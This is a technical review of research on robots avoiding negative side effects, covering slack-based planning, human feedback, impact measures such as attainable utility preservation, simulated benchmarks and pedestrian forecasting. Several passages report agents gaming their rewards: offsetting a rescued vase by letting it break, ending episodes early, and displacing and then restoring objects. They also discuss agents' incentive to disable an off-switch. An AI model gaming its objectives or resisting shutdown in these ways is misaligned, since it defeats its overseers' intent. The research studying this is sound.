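A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with N = 0 on every trajectory the policy can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable, for example when the rug covers the whole floor. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, and every route passes so close to the rug that a slip could push the box onto it, the effect also counts as unavoidable, even if it is rare.

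### Learning the penalty and replanning

The robot first collects feedback about which actions cause harm in which states. It then fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty for actions that received no feedback. Finally, it plans again with two objectives in strict order, first completing the task and then minimizing the predicted penalty.

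With this ordering, nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to keep a rug clean. But if the robot must do its task perfectly, the penalty can only break ties between routes that are equally good for the task. The researchers therefore add a slack, δ, the amount of expected task reward the robot may give up to reduce harm.

Suppose the shortest route for the box takes 10 steps and crosses the rug, and the shortest route around the rug takes 14. Each step costs 1, and for now later steps count as much as earlier ones. The smallest slack that avoids the harm comes from a short algorithm:

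1. Find the best route while ignoring side effects. It costs 10.
2. Delete every action that causes a side effect, here every push onto the rug.
3. Find the best route with the actions that remain. It costs 14.
4. Take the difference, so δ = 14 − 10 = 4.

If no route remains after the deletions, the algorithm returns infinity, and a person has to choose the slack. The robot in the example crosses the rug with a slack of 3 but makes the detour with a slack of 4. It makes that detour even if the box would have left only a faint mark, because the method uses all its slack for any reduction in harm.

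To apply the slack, the planner removes actions that cost the task too much. In each state s, it keeps the set

A₂(s) = {a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, where η = (1 − γ)δ.

Q₁(s, a) is the expected task reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally for the task afterwards. The maximum is over all available actions a′. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the robot loses at most η at every step, its total loss is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ), or δ, the largest loss in task reward the user agreed to.

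That guarantee tightly restricts the robot's choices. With δ = 4 and γ = 0.95, η is 0.2, so the robot may give up at most a fifth of a step in any one state. Leaving the short route for the detour means giving up more than one step in the state where the robot turns, even after discounting. The formula therefore rules out the detour that the slack was meant to allow.

In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on tiny box-pushing problems. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which would take 5 units of slack, exactly the amount it had. The older planner never wrapped the box, even when the researchers gave it a perfect model of the harm. Their new planner treats the slack as one total for the whole trip, so it used all 5 units at once to wrap the box.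 On a 15×15 grid with a slack of 20%, the new planner caused no harm, while the older one caused some in about 97% of runs. With a slack of 15%, the new planner found no solution.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 experiments, in which the older planner reduced harm. Part of the difference may arise because a grid often has many equally short routes, and the planner can choose among them without using any slack. The 2022 software may also have applied the slack more loosely than the formula specifies.

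### Which feedback teaches the most

Saisubramanian and colleagues ran those experiments in two simulated worlds, with five 15×15 layouts of each. In one, the robot pushed a box, and the penalty was 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on another and zero elsewhere. In the other, a car could drive slowly at a cost of 2 per move or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5 for splashing water, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. The researchers compared several ways of learning about these penalties.

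| Feedback | Where the information comes from | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give exact numbers |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | Strict approval treats mild and severe harm alike; lenient approval ignores mild harm |
| Corrections | A person watches the robot and replaces its bad actions | The robot treats every other action in that state as bad |
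| Demonstrations | A person does the task, and the robot compares its own policy | The robot treats every difference as harm and learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |
| Exploration | The robot tries random actions in a simulator that returns the penalty | Most of the data come from near the robot's usual route |

Corrections needed the fewest samples, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time. Random queries and strict approval reduced the penalty considerably after 500 queries. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not always minimise the harm, however many the robot received. This is because if a person walks round a table on the left and the robot would have gone right, the robot marks going right as harmful, whether or not it is. When some harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse because it gave the robot no information about which harm was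 smaller.

Exploration worked well although it covered the least ground, since the robot mainly needs to know about the squares near its own route. That advantage would probably shrink in a new building, where the usual route is different.

The simulated people in these tests followed fixed rules and made no mistakes. Real people may give more positive feedback than the simulated ones did. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a possible trend for users to give a "cuter" robot more positive feedback. In the paper's test game, a standard learning algorithm did badly when two thirds of the feedback was positive.

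The random forest's task was also easy. In the box-pushing world, it used only the type of surface and whether the robot was pushing the box, which makes at most six combinations. In the driving world, it used the speed, the puddle and the pedestrian, which makes eight. Predicting the penalty for unseen states therefore mostly meant applying a few rules to other squares on the map. This is still useful, because a robot that has learned to keep boxes off rugs can do so in a house where the rugs lie elsewhere, if it can recognise a rug. But the rules don't cover new types of surface, such as a freshly varnished floor.

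The researchers also tested robots whose state lacked the relevant features, removing the surface type from the box-pusher's state and the puddles and pedestrians from the car's. Learning suffered because the feedback became contradictory. For example, a person rejects a push in one square and accepts it in another, but the robot can't tell the two squares apart, so more feedback of the same kind doesn't resolve the contradiction.

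### Asking better questions

Each kind of feedback has its own weakness, so a robot could combine several kinds. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses where to ask for feedback and in what format. It groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It picks a format by weighing how much it expects to learn, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to answer, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. In four simulated domains, the resulting penalties were similar to or lower than those of competing methods.

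The researchers say that this did not substantially affect the task, which seems to understate the effect. In their city navigation test, where some harm was unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from about 36 to 49. Most of that increase seems to come from protecting the grass, however, since a robot with perfect knowledge of the penalties averaged about 51. The method also assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, and the researchers have not yet tested it in a user study.

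*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the problem that a physical correction can have several explanations. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the cup beside the laptop and from the edge of the table, so the robot can't tell which of these mattered. In the paper's method, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the objects, until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path stays fixed, only the object that moved can explain why the motion became acceptable.

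In one test, a harmless cup stood next to a laptop that the robot had to avoid. None of the learning models identified the laptop as the thing to avoid when they were taught by correcting the robot's arm. One model did when it was taught by moving the objects instead, using a hand-built description of each object's position relative to the robot's gripper. This could matter a great deal in new surroundings, where a robot can still use a rule about avoiding laptops but not one about avoiding a corner of the old table. The researchers moved the objects themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would do.

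Another option is to replace the person with a learned model that scores the robot's progress from video. *CriticHack* (2026) tested this on a simulated task in which the robot had to open the correct drawer. Training on scores from Robometer, a visual reward model, raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised failures involving the wrong object by about 11, apparently because Robometer scored some harmful behavior as progress. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion, which did not account for harm, raised success by about 14 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged.

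Such scoring models may need more data on bad behaviour, as *Position* (2026) argues for robot reward models. It reports that adding labelled failures improved accuracy by about 10%, even on the hardest tasks, which involved using tools and pouring liquid. Its tests covered robots working at tables, where a dropped object is easy to see.

Robots can also learn from their own accidents. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot turned on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. From then on, it checked the area its base would sweep before every base movement. Another robot drove its elbow into a camera, and afterwards kept to more natural arm postures and stayed away from the cameras. The rule about the swept area should work in any room. But a robot can learn this way only after an accident has happened, and only if it detects the accident, which is harder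 when a splash ruins a phone than when the robot hits something.

### Serious, delayed and shared effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their feedback method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, appear immediately after a single action, always occur when the robot takes that action in that state, and do not prevent the robot from completing its task. The Tallinn injuries fail at least three of these conditions because they were serious, resulted from a driver braking some time after the robot set off, and would not have happened on every such crossing. A method that ranks the task first would also put the delivery ahead of the passengers' safety. The researchers say that their ordering may have to change for safety-critical effects.

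Some harm also builds up over a trip rather than coming from any single action. One splash may be tolerable, but a car that speeds through every puddle on its route is a nuisance. Srivastava and colleagues predict the severity of such harm at the end of a trip with a finite state controller, a small program that moves between a few memory states during the trip. In their box-pushing test, the harm was mild if the robot dirtied up to 25% of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. A controller with eight memory states, trained on 75 trips, predicted the right category for about 91% of new trips. Those trips took place in the same kind of grid world, so the result is weak evidence of how well the controller would work in unfamiliar places.

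Other harm occurs only when several robots act at once, as with the Coco robots that filled a pavement in Chicago. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. In the paper's method, a central monitor detects the combined effect and divides the penalty among the robots, and each robot then replans separately.

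A robot's share of the penalty depends on how far the penalty would have fallen if that robot alone had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf. In an invented example, two robots together incur a penalty of 10, the highest possible. The penalty would have been 4 if only robot A had carried a different shelf, and 8 if only robot B had. The formula gives each robot a score of half the sum of the highest possible penalty and the reduction it could have achieved, so A scores (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and B scores (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Dividing the penalty in proportion to these scores gives A about 5.7 points and B about 4.3. The rule therefore spreads responsibility rather evenly, since A could have reduced the penalty by three times as much as B but receives only a third more of the blame.

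In a test with two small wheeled robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from about 40% to 10%, on a map where they could not avoid all harm. In simulations with 100 robots, planning took about 19 minutes for the warehouse but almost five hours for a shared kitchen, which is too slow for a fleet whose routes change all day. The monitor also works only if the bad combined effects are specified in advance. With a suitable penalty for crowding, a monitor like this could have flagged the planned routes in Chicago. It would not have helped if, as Coco's statement suggests, the routes changed by mistake at the last moment.

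### Changing the place instead of the robot

If the robot can't learn about the rug, someone can roll it up, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The robot shares sample routes with a designer, usually the user, who estimates the harm and looks through a list of possible changes. The value of a change is the penalty it prevents minus its cost. Removing a rug to prevent a penalty of 5 is worthwhile if it costs 4, but if it costs 6, the benefit has to add up over many trips.

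The designer tries the best change on the shared map, and the robot plans again. If the robot can no longer do its task within its slack, the designer drops that change and tries the next. The process ends when the remaining harm is small enough, when no remaining change would reduce the harm enough to justify making it, or when the list runs out. Some changes, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug, leave the robot's route unchanged and work even if its model doesn't include rugs.

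In a box-pushing test of shaping, the designer could choose from 24 changes to the room but could not make the robot's route longer. After seeing at most five sample routes, the designer found a change that removed all the harm, including harm that was unavoidable in the original room. Feedback failed in the same test because the robot's state did not include the rug. In a driving test with potholes, the designer could fill them or lower the speed limit. A designer who tried every change removed all the harm after ten sample routes, but one who tried only four changes could not remove all of it.

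Companies already make similar changes to help their robots work. The researchers mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare. In Tallinn, the equivalent would be to move the illuminated advertisement from behind the traffic light, but neither Starship nor the bus passengers own the street. Shaping suits homes and warehouses, where one person or company controls the space and benefits from the change. People also have to reshape each new place, because the robot itself has learned nothing. A change can also cause new harm if the robot later does a different task or shares the space with other robots. Saisubramanian and colleagues say their method does not account for this.

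### Blind spots left by simulation

Robots that train in simulation have a further problem, because a simulator contains only what its builders put in. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, imagine a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. It sees an ambulance as a big white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. Changing the policy would not solve this, since the car would then pull over for every big white car. The researchers instead teach the car to recognize where its view of the world is unreliable, so it can ask for help there.

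A blind spot here is an observation that matches at least one real situation in which the robot's chosen action is unacceptable. "Big white car ahead" is a blind spot if the vehicle is occasionally an ambulance and driving on would then be unacceptable, even if it is nearly always an ordinary car. This makes the labels hard to interpret. A hundred reports that driving on was fine do not prove that the observation is safe, but one reliable report of an unacceptable action proves that it is a blind spot. Demonstrations add a second kind of noise, because a person may act differently from the robot even when both actions are fine.

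Unacceptable actions are also rare. In New Electronics' *Finding AI blind spots*, Ramakrishnan said that a system could therefore learn to predict that every situation is safe. The researchers' software first estimates how noisy the labels are and combines all the labels for each observation into one. It then trains a classifier that covers unlabelled observations, giving the rare blind spots extra weight, and adjusts its probabilities to match how often blind spots really occur. When the probability of a blind spot is high enough, the robot asks a person.

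In two simple games, this method found blind spots better than the baselines did and helped the robot decide when to ask for help. Corrections were informative, but demonstrations sometimes didn't reveal important errors, because a competent person never got into the situations where the robot would fail. Imperfect demonstrators helped because their more varied behaviour made it easier to separate safe observations from unsafe ones.

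Unlike most of the alarms that robots use during operation, the method doesn't look for unusual inputs, because the ambulance looks normal to the car. The car can therefore learn about the blind spot only if something it does perceive, such as size or colour, tends to go with ambulances. If the link is weak, the car will ask about every white van, and many cars asking at once can cause problems, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

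The person who answers must also see what the robot misses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the helper observes the true state of the world. The Waymo worker in Michigan who said that a school bus had no active signals was presumably looking at images from the car, and a helper who relies on such images may share some of the car's blind spots. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) had the robot identify features that a person uses and the robot lacks, and passed control between the two to avoid dangerous errors. That works best when the person can see the flashing lights directly from the street, which is rarely practical for a fleet of driverless cars.

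## Penalties for changes the task does not require

Feedback from people covers only the harms that somebody has noticed. Impact measures are an attempt to limit the rest. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent has changed the world compared with a baseline. The robot loses reward in proportion to the score, so nobody has to list vases, rugs or bus passengers. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for one step as

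r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the robot has reached, b is the baseline state, and d measures how far apart the two states are. The factor β sets how heavily changes are penalized relative to the task reward, so the robot can still make the changes its task requires. A robot making an omelette gains far more reward from breaking the eggs than it loses in penalties, but walking through a vase saves it only a second or so, which is too little to outweigh the penalty.

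The designer still has to choose a baseline and a way to measure the difference from it. Some natural choices make the robot behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent with no penalty usually walked to its goal and left the dish alone. An agent with a starting-state baseline and a sensitive measure of change took the dish off the belt, because the customer would have eaten it and changed the world permanently. A household robot with this baseline might take the milk away from someone who is pouring it.

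The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But when the robot's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the inaction world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. In the tests, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

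*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot no longer has a reason to offset its earlier action. To catch delayed effects, the robot simulates several steps ahead, comparing what happens if it acts once and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing throughout.

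This baseline also has a flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a robot that leaves a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, which it must do anyway. From then on, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. That can bring back offsetting, since closing the door also offsets something the robot did, though in this case the offsetting is welcome.

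The same gap would have affected the Tallinn robot. While it waits at the kerb, doing nothing lets the bus drive past, so with a good enough model it would be penalised for the braking it causes by setting off. Once it is in the road, doing nothing means standing in front of the bus, so hard braking becomes the default and the robot has no incentive to get out of the way.

By definition, stepwise inaction also gives no penalty for standing still. The robot that Emily Ackerman met on the curb ramp in Pittsburgh would have received no penalty for staying there. It might have been penalized for driving onto the ramp, but only if its simulation had included a wheelchair user who was about to need it. Doing nothing is also a bad default for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill the passenger's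 coffee anyway, so the car would receive no penalty for spilling it.

### Measuring the difference

One could measure deviation by whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. This treats every irreversible action as equally bad, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages over all the states that the robot might want to reach:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

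|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room with a crate has ten possible arrangements, and the robot could produce all ten if it did nothing. If it pushes the crate sideways, it ends up on the other side and can no longer restore the original arrangement, but it can still produce the other nine. The penalty is 1/10 = 0.1. If it pushes the crate into a corner, it can produce only three, and the penalty is 7/10 = 0.7. The cruder measure gives 1 in both cases. In a gridworld (a small simulated world made of squares) with a similar crate, the cruder measure failed with every baseline. Relative reachability succeeded with all of them.

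Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the robot pays for changing its ability to pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the robot can expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives an invented worked example in which a robot with two auxiliary goals fetches a plate from a table with a glass on it.

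| Action | Task reward | Q, fill the glass | Q, stack the plates | Scaled penalty | Total at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep the arm across | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Reach round the glass | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.87 |

With no penalty, the robot sweeps its arm across and breaks the glass, but with a penalty weight λ above about 0.22, it reaches around the glass. λ can also be too large. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so finishing earned 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished.

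The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The researchers chose this because a robot that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that. The drawback is that the formula also penalises changes people would welcome, such as mending the glass.

The full method with a perfect model achieved the best possible outcome in all five small gridworlds. In four of them, the agent completed its task without the side effect. In the fifth, it could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, and it left the task unfinished instead. Each simpler version failed at least one test. With a starting-state baseline, for example, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. In the crate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough. This supports the idea that actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many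 others, including the ones people care about, but that holds more easily in a gridworld with a few dozen states than in a larger environment.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because someone may later want to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the robot extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, and treat every possible state as an equally likely goal. A goal n steps away has value γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor.

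On its own, this reward makes the robot take the sushi, because sushi that someone has eaten can't be used in future tasks. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reference robot that has followed the baseline, for example by doing nothing. If the real robot needs n steps to reach a goal and the reference robot needs n′, the value becomes γ^max(n, n′). A goal that the reference robot can't reach is worth nothing to the real robot, so it gains nothing by keeping the sushi from being eaten. The researchers prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when each action has only one possible outcome, but not when outcomes involve chance.

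In gridworlds with boxes that could get stuck, the exact version caused no side effects, but it ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins to collect. A neural network that approximated the values could handle that world but still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a robot that arranges blocks. The planner adds the expected cost of future tasks to the cost of the current one, so the robot puts a block straight into an unused area and doesn't have to move it again for the next task. This avoids side effects that would make the robot's own later tasks harder, but it doesn't protect anyone whose tasks aren't on the robot's list.

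### Counting what others can no longer do

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation protect the robot's own abilities. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where it can still reach the object but shorter agents can't. Their method counts the goals that others can no longer achieve after the robot carries out its plan.

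In the Canadian wildlife example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, which animals then can't enter. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it makes unreachable. With every weight set to 1, the direct route scores 3. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans well-chosen ones scores 1. The raccoon can then reach the fountain, but not by the path it had planned. Under a stricter score that also counts spoiled plans, this cleaning plan scores 2.

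The weights can also represent uncertainty. If each weight is the probability that a particular animal will want a particular thing next, the best plan is the one least likely to get in the next animal's way.

The researchers compared this with changing as few facts about the world as possible. In the wildlife problem, that reduced unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In a problem about painting floor tiles, it cut the changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Evidently, a plan that changes fewer facts can do more harm than one that changes more, depending on which facts it changes.

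Ordinary planning blocked at least one goal in five of the 12 test problems, three of which were versions of the same problem. The goal-preserving plans blocked no goals in four of these five and one goal in the fifth, the wildlife problem. But they were slow to compute, taking 38 seconds for the wildlife problem instead of half a second. In another problem, adding enough irrelevant objects to triple the total raised the preparation time from about 1 second to almost 50, and an ordinary kitchen contains hundreds of irrelevant objects.

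This method also evaluates only the state the robot leaves behind. A delivery robot that blocks a ramp for a minute and then drives off has made no goal permanently unreachable, so the method does not penalize it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) covers such cases by adding other agents' expected rewards to the robot's own at every step, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient". If the coefficients for others are zero, the robot pursues only its own reward. Another version applies to what happens after the robot has finished and counts only the worst-off agent. That would suit a street where one wheelchair user's loss could have little effect on a sum over a hundred pedestrians.

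All of this requires estimating what other people want. The agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) makes this estimate by assuming that some of its own rewards apply to others too. That assumption could be badly wrong at a curb ramp, because a small robot and a person in a wheelchair need different things from the ramp.

### Tests in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of simulated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent might have to build patterns in marked areas while green patterns, which its reward ignores, are in the way. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe SafeLife in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. Software generates the levels from settings such as grid size and the share of green cells. To score side effects, SafeLife runs the level for another 1,000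 steps after the agent stops, and runs it again from the start without the agent. It measures how much the green cells differ between the two runs. An agent that destroys four of seven stable green cells scores 4/7.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should represent. The agent then learned to pursue this reward, and finally trained on the real task with the penalty.

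In the easiest building task, this agent caused 28% of the side effects that an agent without a penalty caused. It caused 63% in a version with more green cells and about 75% in a task that involved removing cells. In the most chaotic task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. Another agent was penalized for every difference from the starting state. It avoided side effects well when nothing else moved, but in the chaotic task it wandered about and usually earned no reward.

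These agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. The researchers also varied the number of levels, up to a new one for every episode. In the easiest task, the side-effect score rose from about 2.2 with eight levels to about 3.9 with endless new levels (disturbing one pattern adds roughly 4), while reward fell only from about 31 to 26. With 16 numbers instead of one, the agent earned 32 on endless new levels, but its side effects stayed at about 3.9. More varied levels therefore seem to have hurt the agent's ability to avoid damage more than its ability to do the task. Even at the penalty's worst settings, the agent still did better than one without a penalty. All the levels came from the same generator, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of environment.

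### Tests in simulated homes

ManipulaTHOR is a more realistic simulator in which a wheeled robot with an arm picks up an object and carries it elsewhere. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) show a robot that moves a pot from the stove to the table and succeeds by the usual measure. On the way, it knocks a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter and pushes the coffee maker across the kitchen.

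Disturbance here is the total distance of all other objects from where they started. The robot loses reward when this distance grows and regains it when the distance shrinks. It therefore loses almost no reward overall if it pushes a chair aside and then puts it back, and the trained robots did something like this in about 5% of runs. The measure uses a starting-state baseline, which works because nobody else lives in these homes. In a real home, the robot would also lose reward when a person moved a mug, and could regain it by returning the mug.

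The robots trained in 19 scenes. The table shows their results in five new scenes with new objects. A clean success means the total disturbance at the end was less than about 1 cm.

| Training | Success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Disturbance penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Task first, then penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Task first, then penalty, with disturbance prediction | 81.3% | 47.1% |

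Robots trained with the penalty from the start often learned to pick up the object and end the episode at once, before they could knock anything over. Training them on the task before adding the penalty solved that problem, but about 42% of the successful runs in the third row still left something out of place.

In the last row, the robot also learned to predict whether its next action would disturb anything, using correct answers from the simulator. This raised clean success by only 0.6 percentage points. An unrelated exercise, in which the robot worked out which action it had just taken, raised clean success to 46.9%, almost the same result. The robot never consulted its prediction before moving. Learning to predict disturbances only shaped the network that chose the actions, so the result doesn't show how much a robot would gain by checking the prediction and picking another action.

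How far an object moves is a poor measure of some household damage, because a phone can get soaked without moving. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, therefore measures disarrangement both by how far objects have moved and by changes in their logical state, such as whether a drawer is open. The benchmark includes 500 demonstrations by people in virtual reality, so a robot's disarrangement could also be compared with a person's during the same activity. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) extends the set to 1,000 activities, based on a survey of what people want robots to do.

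### When the predictions are wrong

Most of these penalties are calculated by subtracting one predicted outcome from another, so a robot with a wrong model calculates the wrong penalty. Suppose the robot in the plate example wrongly predicts that the glass cannot break. Its predicted ability to fill the glass stays at 10, so the penalty for sweeping the arm across falls to zero. Sweeping then scores 1.0 and reaching round scores 0.87, so the robot sweeps its arm across and breaks the glass, even though the penalty formula has not changed.

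A robot's lack of knowledge can affect the penalty in the same way as its errors. In the 2018 experiments, the agent treated every state as unreachable from every other until it had seen a way to get there. A robot that did the same in a new building would find almost everything unreachable whether it acted or not. The two predictions would be nearly the same, so the penalty would be close to zero where the robot knows least. The 2018 experiments also used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

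An impact measure arguably requires less knowledge than a full list of harms. The SafeLife agent protected many green cells without any information that they mattered. Such a measure helps a robot judge side effects, but the robot must still predict that the glass will break.

An agent can also learn the baseline from experience. In the future-tasks experiments, the agent recorded what happened when it did nothing, and it assumed that nothing would change in situations where it had never tried doing nothing. This worked about as well as an exact model in those gridworlds, but the assumption would be badly wrong for a robot in front of a moving bus.

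A robot can also operate without a model after training. Ni and colleagues needed the simulator's record of moved objects only during training, and some of the caution the robot learned carried over to unseen scenes. Learned world models could supply better predictions, and Klassen and colleagues urge researchers to train models on more of an action's effects than the task requires. They also suggest that, while carrying out a plan, robots keep track of side effects that have occurred or still might.

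*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the newest approach, which adjusts the strength of the penalty during use. The penalty on a software agent rises after each harmful outcome and falls slowly after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target even when conditions change. For a robot, someone would have to notice each harm, and the cautious default would have to be safe, but stopping on a ramp, for example, is not.

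The work described here took place entirely in simulators, symbolic planners and software, so it tested none of these replies on a physical robot. The closest physical test is the one Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran with two small wheeled robots, but there people had specified the bad outcomes in advance. One practical difficulty is that SafeLife can rerun a level without the agent and compare the results, but nobody can rerun an evening on a real street without the robot, so the correct score there can only be estimated.

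## Predicting how people will react to the robot

Before moving, a robot can forecast what the people nearby will do if it waits and what they will do if it sets off. The difference between the two forecasts is the robot's predicted side effect on those people. Most forecasting software doesn't make this comparison, because it predicts where people will walk without considering the robot's next move.

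### How a forecaster works

A trajectory forecaster uses the recent positions of nearby people and vehicles, tracked by the robot's cameras or lidar, and often a map of kerbs, lanes and crossings. It returns several possible future paths for each person, each with a probability. For a woman walking towards a junction, it might give 0.7 to her staying on the pavement and 0.3 to her turning onto the crossing. In a common test, the forecaster gets 3.2 seconds of movement and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) applies this test to people tracked by a robot on an Austrian campus.

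Researchers score a forecast by how far it lies from the path the person actually took. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all T time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Here p̂ₜ is the predicted position at step t and pₜ is the actual position. If a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 metres over four steps, its ADE is 0.6 metres and its FDE is 1.2 metres.

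Since a forecaster returns several paths, researchers often score only the path closest to the one the person took. This can make the forecaster look more useful than it is. Suppose five of the six paths for the woman stay on the pavement, and the sixth enters the road with a probability of 1%. If she crosses, the forecast scores very well, but a robot that planned by those probabilities would hardly have slowed down.

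### Forecasts in a new city or after dark

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, ran the largest of the recent transfer tests. They trained the same forecasting network separately on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23 without further training, for a total of 552 training-test pairs. A second network summarised the movement in each dataset as a statistical distribution. Forecasting error tended to increase with the distance between the training and test distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the rankings agreed perfectly). Comparing only average speeds gave a correlation of 0.62.

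A company could record a few hours of traffic in a new city and estimate how well its forecaster will do there before sending any robots. It could use these estimates to rank cities by expected error, but not to determine whether the error is small enough to be safe.

How well a model transfers between two datasets also depends on which one it was trained on. Waymo's large driving dataset covers most of what happens in nuScenes, a smaller one from the United States and Singapore, but nuScenes covers Waymo's data poorly. The five standard pedestrian datasets, recorded in Switzerland and Cyprus and released in 2007 and 2009, differ greatly from nearly all the street datasets, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a model will predict people's movements on a busy road. Retraining a model on data from a new city improves its predictions there but can worsen them in the old one.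 In 20 further pairs of datasets, Westny and colleagues found that this loss tended to be larger when the two datasets were less alike.

A simpler forecaster can predict better than a more complex one in a new place. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to write and gradually improve short rule-based forecasters. After training on the Swiss and Cypriot recordings, these rules significantly outperformed three recent neural networks on footage from Stanford's campus that neither the rules nor the networks had trained on.

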